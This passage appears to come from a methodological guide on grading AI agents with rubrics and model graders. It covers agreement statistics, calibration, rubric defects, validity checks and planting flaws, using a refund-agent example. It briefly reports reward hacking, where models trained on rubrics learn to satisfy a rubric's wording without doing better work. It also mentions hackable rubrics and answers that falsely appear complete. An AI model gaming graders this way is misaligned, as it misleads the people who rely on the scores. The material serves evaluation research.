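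The effect tended to be largest for qualities such as coherence and relevance, and smallest where the grader could compare the response with a source text. Safety was one of the exceptions and was among the worst affected. Kim and colleagues offer this pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, a criterion such as "the agent says that the refund is $100" should be fairly robust, and more so than a five-level rating of clarity.

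Kim and colleagues' remedy is to grade in both directions and average the results. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but the gains were small and grading twice doubles the cost. Another option is to have the grader pick a description and let software attach the number afterwards, as Autorubric can. Kim and colleagues didn't test this option or pass-or-fail verdicts.

### Which choice suits which case

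| Choice | Conditions with some evidence behind them |
|---|---|
| One rubric and one overall score | The rubric is already clear, and the experts who set the standard also gave one overall score. |
| Criteria specific to the task | General criteria produce ties because good and bad work both meet them. |
| One call per criterion | The grader is a small or older model, or it marks nearly everything as met when it sees the whole list. |
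| All criteria in one call, with a verdict on each | The grader is a newer model, the work is short, and cost matters. |
| A total score | The team is comparing averages over many trials and has checked the weights against experts' overall judgements. |
| Pass or fail | The requirement has a threshold that the team can defend, such as a completed identity check. |
| About five levels | Quality varies by degree, and people have scored real examples to serve as anchors. |

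Most of this evidence comes from essays, chats and short answers, but the shop can test the choices on its own agent for little money. The manager can grade 50 transcripts herself and compare her grades with a model's, using one overall rubric, separate criteria in one call, and one call per criterion. She should include plenty of trials where the agent skipped the identity check or botched the explanation, because a grader that passes everything would look perfect on 50 good trials.

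## Can different graders apply a rubric the same way?

Suppose the model's grades differ from the shop manager's on eight of her 50 transcripts. The model may be wrong, but another experienced manager might have disagreed with her just as often. In that case the rubric needs work, and a better model wouldn't help much. The shop should measure how well two people agree before it compares a model with either of them.

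The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which two graders give the same verdict. If two managers each pass or fail 100 transcripts and agree on 90, their agreement is 90%, but very different sets of verdicts can produce that figure.

| | Mostly good transcripts | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both managers fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first passes | 5 | 5 |
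| Only the second passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement the graders would reach if they gave out the same number of passes at random. In the first column, each manager passes 90% of the transcripts. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Their actual agreement of 90% covers 8 of the 18 points between chance and perfection, which gives 0.44. In the second column chance agreement is 50%, and the managers cover 40 of the remaining 50 points, which gives 0.80.

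The difference matters if the shop wants to find bad trials. In the first column, each manager fails ten transcripts, five of which the other manager passes. In the second, each manager fails 50, only five of which the other passes.

A low kappa doesn't always mean worse graders, though. Suppose each of two graders makes independent mistakes on 5% of transcripts. Their expected kappa is 0.81 if half of the transcripts are good, but only 0.45 if 95% are good. The usual labels, such as "substantial" for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, are the same regardless of how many transcripts are good. Kappa is also less stable when failures are rare. If the managers in the first column had agreed to fail one more transcript, their kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52, compared with a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 in the second column. This is another reason to include plenty of bad trials in the sample.

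### More graders, finer scales and missing scores

Basic kappa compares two graders and counts every disagreement equally, so on a five-level scale, scores of 4 and 5 count as much disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same and also works with more than two graders and with missing scores. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The team chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* uses alpha for five model graders that occasionally return an unusable answer. On scales of three or five levels, larger gaps count for more, while pass-or-fail verdicts are simply the same or different. Alpha would also suit a shop where three managers share 200 transcripts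 and only two of them grade each one.

For numerical scores, such as a rubric total out of 100, the usual choice is an intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the transcripts rather than from differences between graders or random error. It has several forms, which can give different results. If one grader always scores ten points below another, the "consistency" form ignores the gap, while the "absolute agreement" form counts it as disagreement. The consistency form is enough if both graders score every agent and only the ranking matters. If agents need 80 points to pass, the absolute agreement form is necessary.

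### Calibrating people, then the model

Calibration is the process of getting graders to apply a rubric alike. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, calibrated people first and a model grader afterwards. They were grading the work of coding agents on 11 dimensions, from whether the code runs to how readable it is, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each. The procedure went roughly as follows:

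1. Two people with at least two years' experience in software development grade the same work independently and write down a reason for every score.
2. The team compares their scores and reasons to find anchors that allow more than one reading.
3. It rewrites those anchors.
4. The two people grade independently again, and the team repeats the cycle until they agree well enough.
5. A third person reads both sets of scores and reasons, inspects the work, and sets a reference score.
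6. The model grades the work using the people's rubric. The team then revises the model's instructions over several rounds and compares each version with the reference scores, which stay fixed along with the dimensions and weights.

At the shop, two managers might disagree about a customer who gave the right email address but the wrong order number. Their reasons would show that one thinks a matching email is enough. The shop can then add to the anchor that both must match, and use this case as the example of a failed check. For step 4, it should use transcripts the managers haven't discussed, because otherwise they may just remember what they agreed.

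The sixth step was necessary because the human graders' rubric didn't work well enough for the model. Experienced developers could judge for themselves whether a defect was serious, but the model needed instructions on what evidence to inspect, where one level ended and the next began, and how to avoid counting one defect under two dimensions. For robustness, for example, the model has to check what the program does after it catches an error, including whether it silently ignores the error. Having a model elaborate a rubric often makes grading worse, but here the team could check every change against human scores.

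Repeated revision may fit the instructions too closely to the work the team used to tune them. The team should set aside some graded transcripts and use them only for the final test of the model.

### Results that depend on the statistic

After calibration, Shi and colleagues compared the grades on 56 pieces of work. The model agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether the work was usable at all on a given dimension, meaning it scored above zero. The two annotators' agreement with the reference was 92.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model can replace some human grading.

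The kappas are much less encouraging. The average across dimensions, weighted by importance, was 0.34 between the two annotators and 0.17 between the model and the reference.

Graders can have high agreement but a low kappa when most work gets the same grade. For robustness, the model's kappa was exactly zero against both the annotators and the reference, as happens when a grader gives everything the same score. The model's robustness scores were also never more than one level away from the reference, but on a scale from 0 to 2, always answering 1 guarantees that result.

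The two human graders didn't agree equally well on every dimension either. Their kappa was 0.62 on whether the code runs but 0.00, no better than chance, on readability. No model could have matched both of them on readability, so it would help the shop to check agreement on each dimension before blaming the model.

The reference scores have their own problems. The third annotator had seen the first two annotators' scores, which probably pulled the reference towards them and made people look better than the model. The third annotator also clearly had a different standard on one dimension, "feature richness", which covers the useful extras that an agent adds beyond the request. The reference there was on average 0.7 points higher than the first two annotators' scores, a large gap on a scale that only goes up to 2. The team then tuned the model towards the third annotator's view.

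### Repeated runs and different models

A model grader can disagree with its own earlier verdict, with another model or with a person, and these are worth measuring separately. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures all three for a benchmark in which coding agents answer questions about software, write tests and reorganise code. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria, and the team dropped any that at least two of three reviewers considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. The grading prompt tells the model to decide only whether the described behaviour is present, not whether it is desirable.

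| Comparison | Material | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself, over five runs | 510 criteria on 30 answers | 0.98 |
| Three different models with each other | 1,306 verdicts | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| People with Gemini 3 Pro | 200 verdicts | 0.78 |
| People with GPT-5 | 200 verdicts | 0.84 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 verdicts | 0.88 |

Running the same grader again changed the results very little, while switching to a different model changed them much more. The comparisons used different models and material, so the size of the gap is approximate. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the grader's version fixed and comparing only scores from the same grader. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 as their grader, although with 200 verdicts its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

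Zhang and colleagues' audit of MCP-Atlas showed that not every grader is this repeatable. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, GPT-6 Luna gave different scores in 25% of pairs of identical runs when it rated news summaries from 1 to 5, and in 9% when it decided whether medical replies met a criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5, set to minimise randomness, changed its score in 2% of pairs on the summaries and in none on the medical replies. The five-level scale may partly explain why scores changed more often on the summaries.

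Even rare changes in grading between runs can matter in SWE Atlas, because an answer to a question about software passes only if it meets every criterion. The five runs were unanimous on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, so they split on about four. If those four had belonged to four different answers that met every other criterion, the results for four of the 30 answers would have depended on which run was used.

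### Graders that gather their own evidence

Two graders may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. The manager can check the shop's database for the refund, while a model that reads only the transcript has to rely on what the agent's tools reported.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews graders that are themselves agents. Such a grader can run the code, query the database or look up a source, and base its verdict on what it finds. The survey notes that a transcript may omit the state of the environment, and that the model may lack facts it needs, such as the current dosage of a drug. It compares five of these graders on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test which answer people prefer, so they may rarely require a grader to look for evidence.

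The best case for such graders comes from Google DeepMind's *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on professional tasks involving drawings, maps, medical images and charts. Most of the tasks require a finished file, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Extracting the text from a slide deck loses its charts and layout, and a picture of a spreadsheet hides its formulas, so the grader, which uses GPT-6 Luna, can look at rendered pages and run code on the files. It doesn't receive the agent's input files, because each criterion already contains the expected value or property.

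Three experts independently graded one piece of work from each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The grader agreed with them on 96.2% of verdicts, compared with 57.6% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time by the same formula, but they had the much harder job of deciding which of two pieces of work was better.

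The grader disagreed with the experts' majority verdict on 3.8% of criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. In some of the wrong passes, the grader gave credit for a correct figure that appeared somewhere in the work, even though the agent's final answer was different. In some of the wrong fails, it read the code of an interactive page without running it. MKA has about 71 criteria per task, so an error rate of 3.8% would mean two or three mistakes in each piece of work. Singh and colleagues sensibly don't require an agent to meet every criterion, since a single wrong verdict could then fail the whole task.

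The 96.2% figure is for the whole grader, so it doesn't show how much the ability to open files contributed. The sample also favoured agreement because it contained only the more heavily weighted criteria, which were mostly factual. Singh and colleagues removed some routine passes to balance the sample.

The grader in Trace2Eval also inspected files and ran programs, but its average kappa was only 0.17. Although it used a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the criteria probably explain much of the difference. A grader can check whether a total is correct by opening the spreadsheet, but after running a program it still has to judge whether the design deserves a 1 or a 2.

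Gathering evidence can also create new disagreements, because a grader may look in different places on different runs. Shi and colleagues run the grader three times, gathering evidence separately each time, and average the scores. They also tell the grader to distinguish defects in the work from failures in its own inspection, so that an agent doesn't lose marks because the grader's browser crashed.

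### Agreeing on the wrong verdict

Teams often treat agreement between graders as evidence that their verdicts are right, which is reasonable if the graders make independent mistakes. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time would then agree on 82% of transcripts, and 99% of those shared verdicts would be correct. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every transcript, but only 90% of their shared verdicts would be correct.

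In a small example from *Agreement Without Alignment*, a HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. The researchers wrote a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed it. According to Haiku's explanation, the reply asked follow-up questions and should fail, but its verdict was that the reply met the criterion. Luna gave no explanation, so its reason is unknown.

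The criterion's negative wording probably contributed to the error. The shop could easily write a similar criterion, such as "the agent doesn't ask for the order number twice". It would be safer to have the grader decide whether the agent asked twice and have code subtract the points if it did.

The paper's main experiment tested whether disagreement between model graders can be used to repair a rubric without human verdicts. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded a sample of work. For each rubric, the researchers identified the clauses the graders disagreed on most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

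On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the graders from an alpha of 0.58 to 0.65, while the control left it at about 0.57. So disagreement helped find the clauses that the graders were reading differently. But the graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical replies and ordinary conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

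On all three kinds of work, agreement with people was slightly lower after disputed clauses were rewritten than after the control, but the differences could be due to chance. The study didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent, so it can't rule out a small benefit or harm. None of the work came from agents carrying out long tasks.

The likely explanation is that an editor can get graders to agree by choosing one reading of an ambiguous clause, without knowing which reading the experts intended. Suppose the refund rubric requires "a successful identity check" and the model graders disagree about whether a matching email is enough. If the editor writes that it is, all five graders would pass agents that never asked for the order number, which the shop's policy requires. The paper recommends using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using a few human verdicts or the experts'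 original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Graders from different companies may check one another better than graders from the same company. On all three kinds of work in the same study, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. But two of the Claude models were larger, so size could also explain the difference.

### The same score for different reasons

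Graders can also give the same score for different reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests how models behave when a user or a situation puts them under pressure. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have start-up experience and pushes the model to withdraw its criticism. The model fails if it defers to the claimed authority instead of keeping to its assessment.

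Five people and a model grader, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of 50 conversations from 1 to 5. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the people's average. They also marked which good and bad behaviours they had seen. Petrova and Burden measured the overlap with the F1 score, where 1 means the model marked the same behaviours as most of the people. The score was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the bad ones.

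The problem may be smaller than the 0.11 indicates. Only eight of the 50 conversations were clear failures, so the graders may have had few bad behaviours to mark. Petrova and Burden also suggest that unclear definitions or the annotation tool could have contributed.

How closely graders need to agree on individual criteria depends on how a team uses the grades. If the team only wants to know which of two agents is better, similar overall scores may be enough. If it uses the criteria to decide what to fix, unreliable grades could lead it to spend a week improving an agent's explanations when customers were annoyed by its repeated questions. The team should therefore measure agreement on the grades it acts on, whether those are overall scores or individual criteria.

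### Keeping only the criteria that graders agree on

There is a good argument for taking agreement more seriously. If several models can't apply a criterion consistently, its verdicts contain a lot of noise, and a rubric may be better without it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove such criteria instead of rewriting them. For each criterion, they count the pieces of work on which all the graders agree and calculate

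(1 + number with full agreement) / (2 + number graded).

A criterion stays in the rubric if its result reaches a threshold, and the strictest threshold tried was 0.80. The added 1 and 2 prevent a criterion from getting a perfect score on very little evidence. If the graders all agreed on 40 of the shop's 50 transcripts, the result would be (40 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 0.79, and the shop would reject the criterion at the 0.80 threshold.

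On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, the strictest filter raised the graders' agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. Nobody used the human verdicts to choose the criteria, so this is evidence that agreement between models can help. For financial reports that support decisions, kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence because the reference verdicts came from a model.

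The higher kappa applies to a smaller rubric, and some of the criteria the filter removed may have been hard for people to grade too. For the financial reports that support decisions, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. At the shop, it would almost certainly keep the criterion about the $100 refund. It might remove one about whether an annoyed customer would understand the explanation, even though the explanation would matter just as much.

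The filter is also a weak guide to which individual legal criteria are sound. A criterion's score on the formula had a correlation of only 0.13 with how well the graders matched people on it. The models gave a positive verdict 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this kind of shared bias. The method also needs at least three graders, because with two it can't distinguish an unclear criterion from an unreliable grader.

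Chen and colleagues' result is broadly consistent with *Agreement Without Alignment*. Removing an ambiguous criterion reduces noise in the score, but rewriting it without asking anyone can replace that noise with a consistent error. A team could use the same formula to list suspect criteria, then have an expert decide which to remove, rewrite or leave for people to grade.

### When experts really disagree

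Graders can still disagree after calibration. Two managers can read the same transcript, understand the anchor the same way and still differ about whether a correct but curt reply is acceptable. More training could get them to agree, but that wouldn't show that either had been wrong.

An average rating can hide disagreement between graders. In Petrova and Burden's study, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.33 on clear failures and 1.01 on borderline conversations. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of about 1 and an average of 3. Five ratings of 3 have the same average, but then all the graders agree that the behaviour is borderline, whereas in the first set most of them have a definite opinion and are split over it.

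A majority vote can also hide disagreement. For the medical replies, *Agreement Without Alignment* compared the graders with the majority of physicians and left out ties, which appears to have removed about 140 of the 799 test items. Leaving out ties is practical when a study needs one right answer per item, but the result then doesn't cover the cases that divided the physicians most evenly.

The shop can tell a difference of view from an error by making sure that both managers have seen the same evidence and then having them grade new transcripts. The disagreement should end if it arose because one manager missed a message and she is shown it, or because they read the anchor differently and the shop makes it clearer. A real difference of view will probably show up as a pattern, such as the same manager repeatedly failing curt replies. The five "schools of thought" among the essay readers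 of 1961 were patterns of this kind.

Averaging the graders' scores is fine when they differ at random. The shop should report systematic differences, especially if they affect which agent it would choose. Suppose the first manager passes agent A on 90% of trials and agent B on 70%, and the second passes A on 50% and B on 70%. Both agents average 70%, although neither manager thinks they are equally good. The shop would learn more from seeing both managers' scores and being told that they disagree about curt replies.

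The shop could also score the competing qualities separately, giving each reply one score for brevity and another for warmth. Two managers who disagree about which quality matters more may still agree on both scores. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for tasks in which two values conflict. Each value has its own criteria, scored from 0 to 2, with each level tied to an observable behaviour, and neither value counts as the right one.

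The identity check needs different treatment because the policy requires both a matching email and an order number. If a manager passes an agent that never asked for the order number, the shop should count her verdict as an error, even if she believes the email is enough. If she thinks the rule is too strict, she can argue for changing the policy.

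## Does the rubric measure what matters?

Two managers can agree on every transcript and still be grading the wrong thing. If one of their criteria is that the agent apologises twice, they can both apply it perfectly, and it will tell the shop almost nothing about how well the agent handled the lamp complaint. The problem is one of *validity*, which is how far a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A rubric's designer can check validity with four questions:

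- Is anything important missing?
- Does the rubric reward anything that doesn't matter?
- Do good trials score higher than poor ones?
- Do the scores predict how the agent will do with real customers?

The same questions apply to outcome checks. For example, the check used for airline tasks fails the third question, because a silent agent scored 38%.

### Eight common defects

For *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) collected 85 rubrics from five sources and had three experts look for faults in each one. People wrote the rubrics from two of the sources, including ResearchRubrics, and automatic methods generated the rest. The experts first wrote free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 turned into a list of defects. The experts then revised the list over four rounds, until it covered every fault they found.

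| Defect | What is wrong with the rubric | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | It uses words such as "clear" without saying what would count. | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | It bundles several requirements into one criterion, or has no structure that a grader can score consistently. | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | It asks for a factual check without supplying the answer or any limits. | 42.1% | 46.7% |
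| Misaligned or rigid | It grades the wrong aim, or is stricter than the task requires. | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | It leaves out at least one expected requirement. | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant criteria | It counts the same behaviour more than once. | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | It gives nearly the same score to work of different quality. | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | It offers an easy top score for work that is no better. | 0.0% | 13.3% |

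The percentages match counts out of 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, not all 85, so a single human-written rubric changes its group's percentage by about five points. Four of the 30 model-written rubrics were hackable and none of the 19 human-written ones were, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also came from different kinds of task. The gap in rigidity is still large enough to take seriously, and it fits the earlier worry that experts turn the details of one ideal answer into requirements.

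Rigidity was also the defect the experts agreed on least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 80% of the time, compared with 87% across all eight defects. They evidently disagreed about when a strict criterion becomes too strict.

Rubrics with more defects led to slightly worse grading. On two of the model-written sets, Qi and colleagues compared a model grader's choice between two answers with a person's choice. The rubrics averaged 3.66 defects where the model and the person disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation was only 0.16, so counting defects is a poor way to predict which rubrics will fail. This may be partly because a duplicated criterion counts as much as a missing one.

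Qi and colleagues also tried four methods of detecting the defects automatically. In one, they gave GPT-5.2 the definitions and asked it to label each rubric. The other three used indirect signs, such as model graders disagreeing about which answer a rubric favours. The table gives each method's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the score for flagging every rubric, assuming the 50 test rubrics had the same mix of defects as the table above.

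| Defect | GPT-5.2 | Best of the other three methods | Flagging every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Redundant criteria | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Low signal | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

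The paper's main result is the score of 0.86 for detecting subjective rubrics, but so many rubrics were subjective that flagging every rubric would do almost as well. GPT-5.2 was more useful for finding rigid and redundant criteria, but it correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics. These scores are also somewhat inflated, because Qi and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same rubrics they used to test it. A team could reasonably ask a model to look for redundant criteria, but a person should think about how an agent might cheat.

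### When a model writes the rubric

Qi and colleagues recommend having a model draft a broad rubric and an expert correct it. There is fairly strong evidence for keeping the expert. *RubricBench* measured what share of the criteria in human-written rubrics also appeared in model-written ones. The best method, which started from general criteria that people had chosen, recovered 53.8%.

One of its examples is a programming request that couldn't be met in full. The human rubric required an answer to say so, while the model's rubric listed implementation details, such as particular software libraries. As a result, an answer that falsely appeared complete passed the model's rubric and one that was honest about its limits failed, the opposite of the human verdicts. Dhole found a milder version of the problem in medicine, where generated rubrics captured the general intent of a question but missed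 the finer clinical requirements.

Qi and colleagues had experts compare each rubric with the task itself and found missing criteria more often in human-written rubrics. *RubricBench* can't detect such omissions because it uses the human rubric as its answer key.

The problems get worse when a model designs the whole evaluation. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants the source code and run records of 20 agents and asked them to design an evaluation for each. The assistants produced more than 12 metrics per agent and favoured measurements such as response time over checks of whether the agent had done its job. Some wrote sensible rubrics in their plans and then wrote code that only counted keywords. For the refund agent, a plan to judge the quality of an explanation might become code that searches for the word "sorry".

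Detailed instructions on evaluation raised the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt from 17.5% to 65%, and experts preferred the new evaluations in 79.5% of comparisons. These results show that the new evaluations were better than the old ones, but not that their scores were right. Part of the comparison was also about how tidy the code was.

### What experts notice after reading the work

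A direct way to find missing criteria is to show experts some finished work, ask what is wrong with it, and check how many of their complaints the rubric covers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) did this with AI-written research papers. Ten scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and said what each follow-up would have to show to succeed. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. Nine agents then attempted every follow-up.

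For the validation, each scientist read three of the resulting papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether any rubric item addressed it and, if so, whether the model grader's verdict matched the scientist's.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
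|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its stated goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What would a reviewer call its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric covered everything it was designed to measure and most of what a reviewer would say, but on quality and impact, the grading reproduced fewer than half of the criticisms. Coverage was also worst on the papers that drew the most criticism, where a good rubric would be most useful.

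Some of the missing criticisms would be hard to turn into criteria. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story. Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items addressed the second complaint, but the grader passed both because the paper compared its method with a long list of others. Adding a criterion wouldn't have helped, because the grader couldn't tell a list of comparisons from an argument.

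The study has two gaps. It counted how many of the scientists' complaints the rubric missed, but not how many rubric items penalised things no scientist objected to. Also, none of the 135 papers met the scientists' full standard, so the study couldn't test whether a paper that did would score well on the rubric.

Another way to test a rubric is to have other people write their own. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) does this for its benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, which has 615 questions about business-school cases. A model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria. Three annotators trained in grading such cases validated a sample. Each annotator wrote a rubric from the question and the instructor's solution, and used it to grade an AI model's answer before seeing the automatic rubric and score.

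All three annotators graded the same ten answers and had the same cases and solutions, but each had a different list of what mattered. Two annotators' scores for the same answer were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, and for one answer the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Most studies of agreement give every grader the same rubric, so they can't detect disagreement about what matters.

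The automatic scores were within ten points of an annotator's score 40% of the time, and were 6.4 points higher on average. Their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.54. The automatic method agreed with the annotators almost as closely as they agreed with one another, though neither agreement was very close.

When the annotators were shown the automatic rubrics, though, they rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the independent scores. A manager shown a reasonable list of criteria for the lamp complaint might well approve it without noticing that it omits the identity check, even though she would have put that check first on her own list.

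Patel and colleagues also found that three different model graders ranked the AI models in the same order, but all three used the same rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that a checklist generally doesn't penalise false or irrelevant material that no criterion mentions.

### Whether better work gets a higher score

A rubric can include all the right qualities and still produce a misleading total. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers graded six student essays and 24 model-written essays in Korean, using 16 criteria worth 100 points altogether. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. They received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for appropriate formality. The students' essays scored best, or tied for best, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing.

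Six student essays are far too few to show who writes better, but they show how much a total score depends on which criteria the rubric includes. The students did best on creativity and phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly about those qualities. A rubric limited to criteria that graders agree on would have left them out.

The last of the four questions is whether scores predict how well the agent works in actual use. The shop could check whether customers whose trials scored badly were more likely to write in again about the same problem. Customer satisfaction alone would be a poor test, because the customer who got $140 may be the most satisfied. The shop would also need to count payments to the wrong people and refunds above the cap.

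Even a good rubric may show a weak correlation here. If the shop releases only agents that score above 90%, it has no results for agents that scored 60%, and the small score differences between the released agents may mostly be noise. Comparing good and bad conversations by the same agent would give the shop a wider range of scores.

### Planting flaws on purpose

The shop can test some of this before release by taking a transcript that everyone considers good, damaging a copy in one specific way, and grading both. If the damaged copy doesn't score lower, something is wrong with the rubric or the grader.

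The idea comes from *mutation testing*, in which software engineers insert bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that tests which catch more planted bugs in ordinary software tend to catch more real ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, applied this method to rubrics:

1. A model compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,000 tasks and lists what was wrong with the rejected ones. It turns the recurring faults into 201 reusable instructions for damaging an answer.
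2. For a new task, one model drafts a rubric and another writes a reference answer.
3. A model applies the relevant instructions to the reference answer, making one damaged copy for each. A separate check confirms that the flaw is present and makes the answer worse.
4. The grader scores the reference answer and the damaged copies.
5. If a flaw costs too little, a model clarifies a criterion, changes a weight or adds a criterion. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it penalises the damaged copies more.

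A flaw counts as detected if

ΔS ≥ δ_total or max Δs_i ≥ δ_item,

where ΔS is the fall in the total score, Δs_i is the fall on criterion i, and the two δ values are thresholds. Both parts are necessary. If the refund rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, an agent that skips the identity check loses only 5% of the total. A threshold of 10% on the total would miss that, but the criterion itself falls from pass to fail. (Whether 5% is a sensible penalty for paying a stranger is a separate problem.)

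On 703 new tasks, the resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best rival method. The gain is useful, but many results were still wrong or tied. The rubrics were also tested on single answers, not agent transcripts.

For the refund agent, the manager could start with these changes to a good transcript:

| Change | Expected effect |
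|---|---|
| Remove the identity check and every later mention of it. | The compliance score falls. |
| Change the refund in the closing message to $120, but leave the payment at $100. | The communication score falls. |
| Add a promise that the other $40 will arrive next month. | The score falls. |
| Add three paragraphs of apology. | The score falls, if the shop cares about brevity. |
| Reword the messages without changing their meaning. | The score stays the same. |

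The false promise exposes a gap in the manager's own rubric. The agent still says the refund is $100 and gives the cap as the reason, so it meets both communication criteria. No other criterion covers promises. She could add one that requires the agent to promise only what the shop's policy allows.

The reworded copy is a control. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly pairs rewrites that should reverse the verdict with changes in wording or format that shouldn't. Controls also guard against graders that flag too many errors. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one error in each of 120 engineering answers and showed graders the affected step with and without the error. A grader got credit only if it flagged the damaged version and not the original.

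A score can also fall for the wrong reason. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning studies, gives full credit only if the grader identifies what changed, how it changed and why that is a problem.

If the score doesn't fall, the manager should grade the damaged copy herself with the same rubric. If she can't justify a lower score either, the rubric needs work; otherwise, the problem is the grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and kept the answers the same, so the grader's verdicts should have reversed too, but only 16.8% did for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Rewriting a criterion won't help much if the grader's verdict depends so little on its meaning. In an example from *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing graders, one item's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10 when only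 the order of the rubric changed.

The shop can plant faults in the agent as well as in its transcripts. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) damaged an airline agent in seven ways, including deleting a cancellation rule and removing the cancellation tool. A set of tasks detects the damage if the agent's pass rate falls by more than ten percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. If the shop deletes the $100 cap from its agent's instructions and the pass rate stays the same, its tasks or criteria aren't testing the cap.

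### Satisfying the wording without doing better work

Planted flaws can only cover faults that somebody has thought of or seen, but training an agent on the rubric can uncover others. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If adding an apology to every message earns a point, the model will learn to do it, even without anything like an intention to cheat.

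*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes of this problem. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. The main experiments trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

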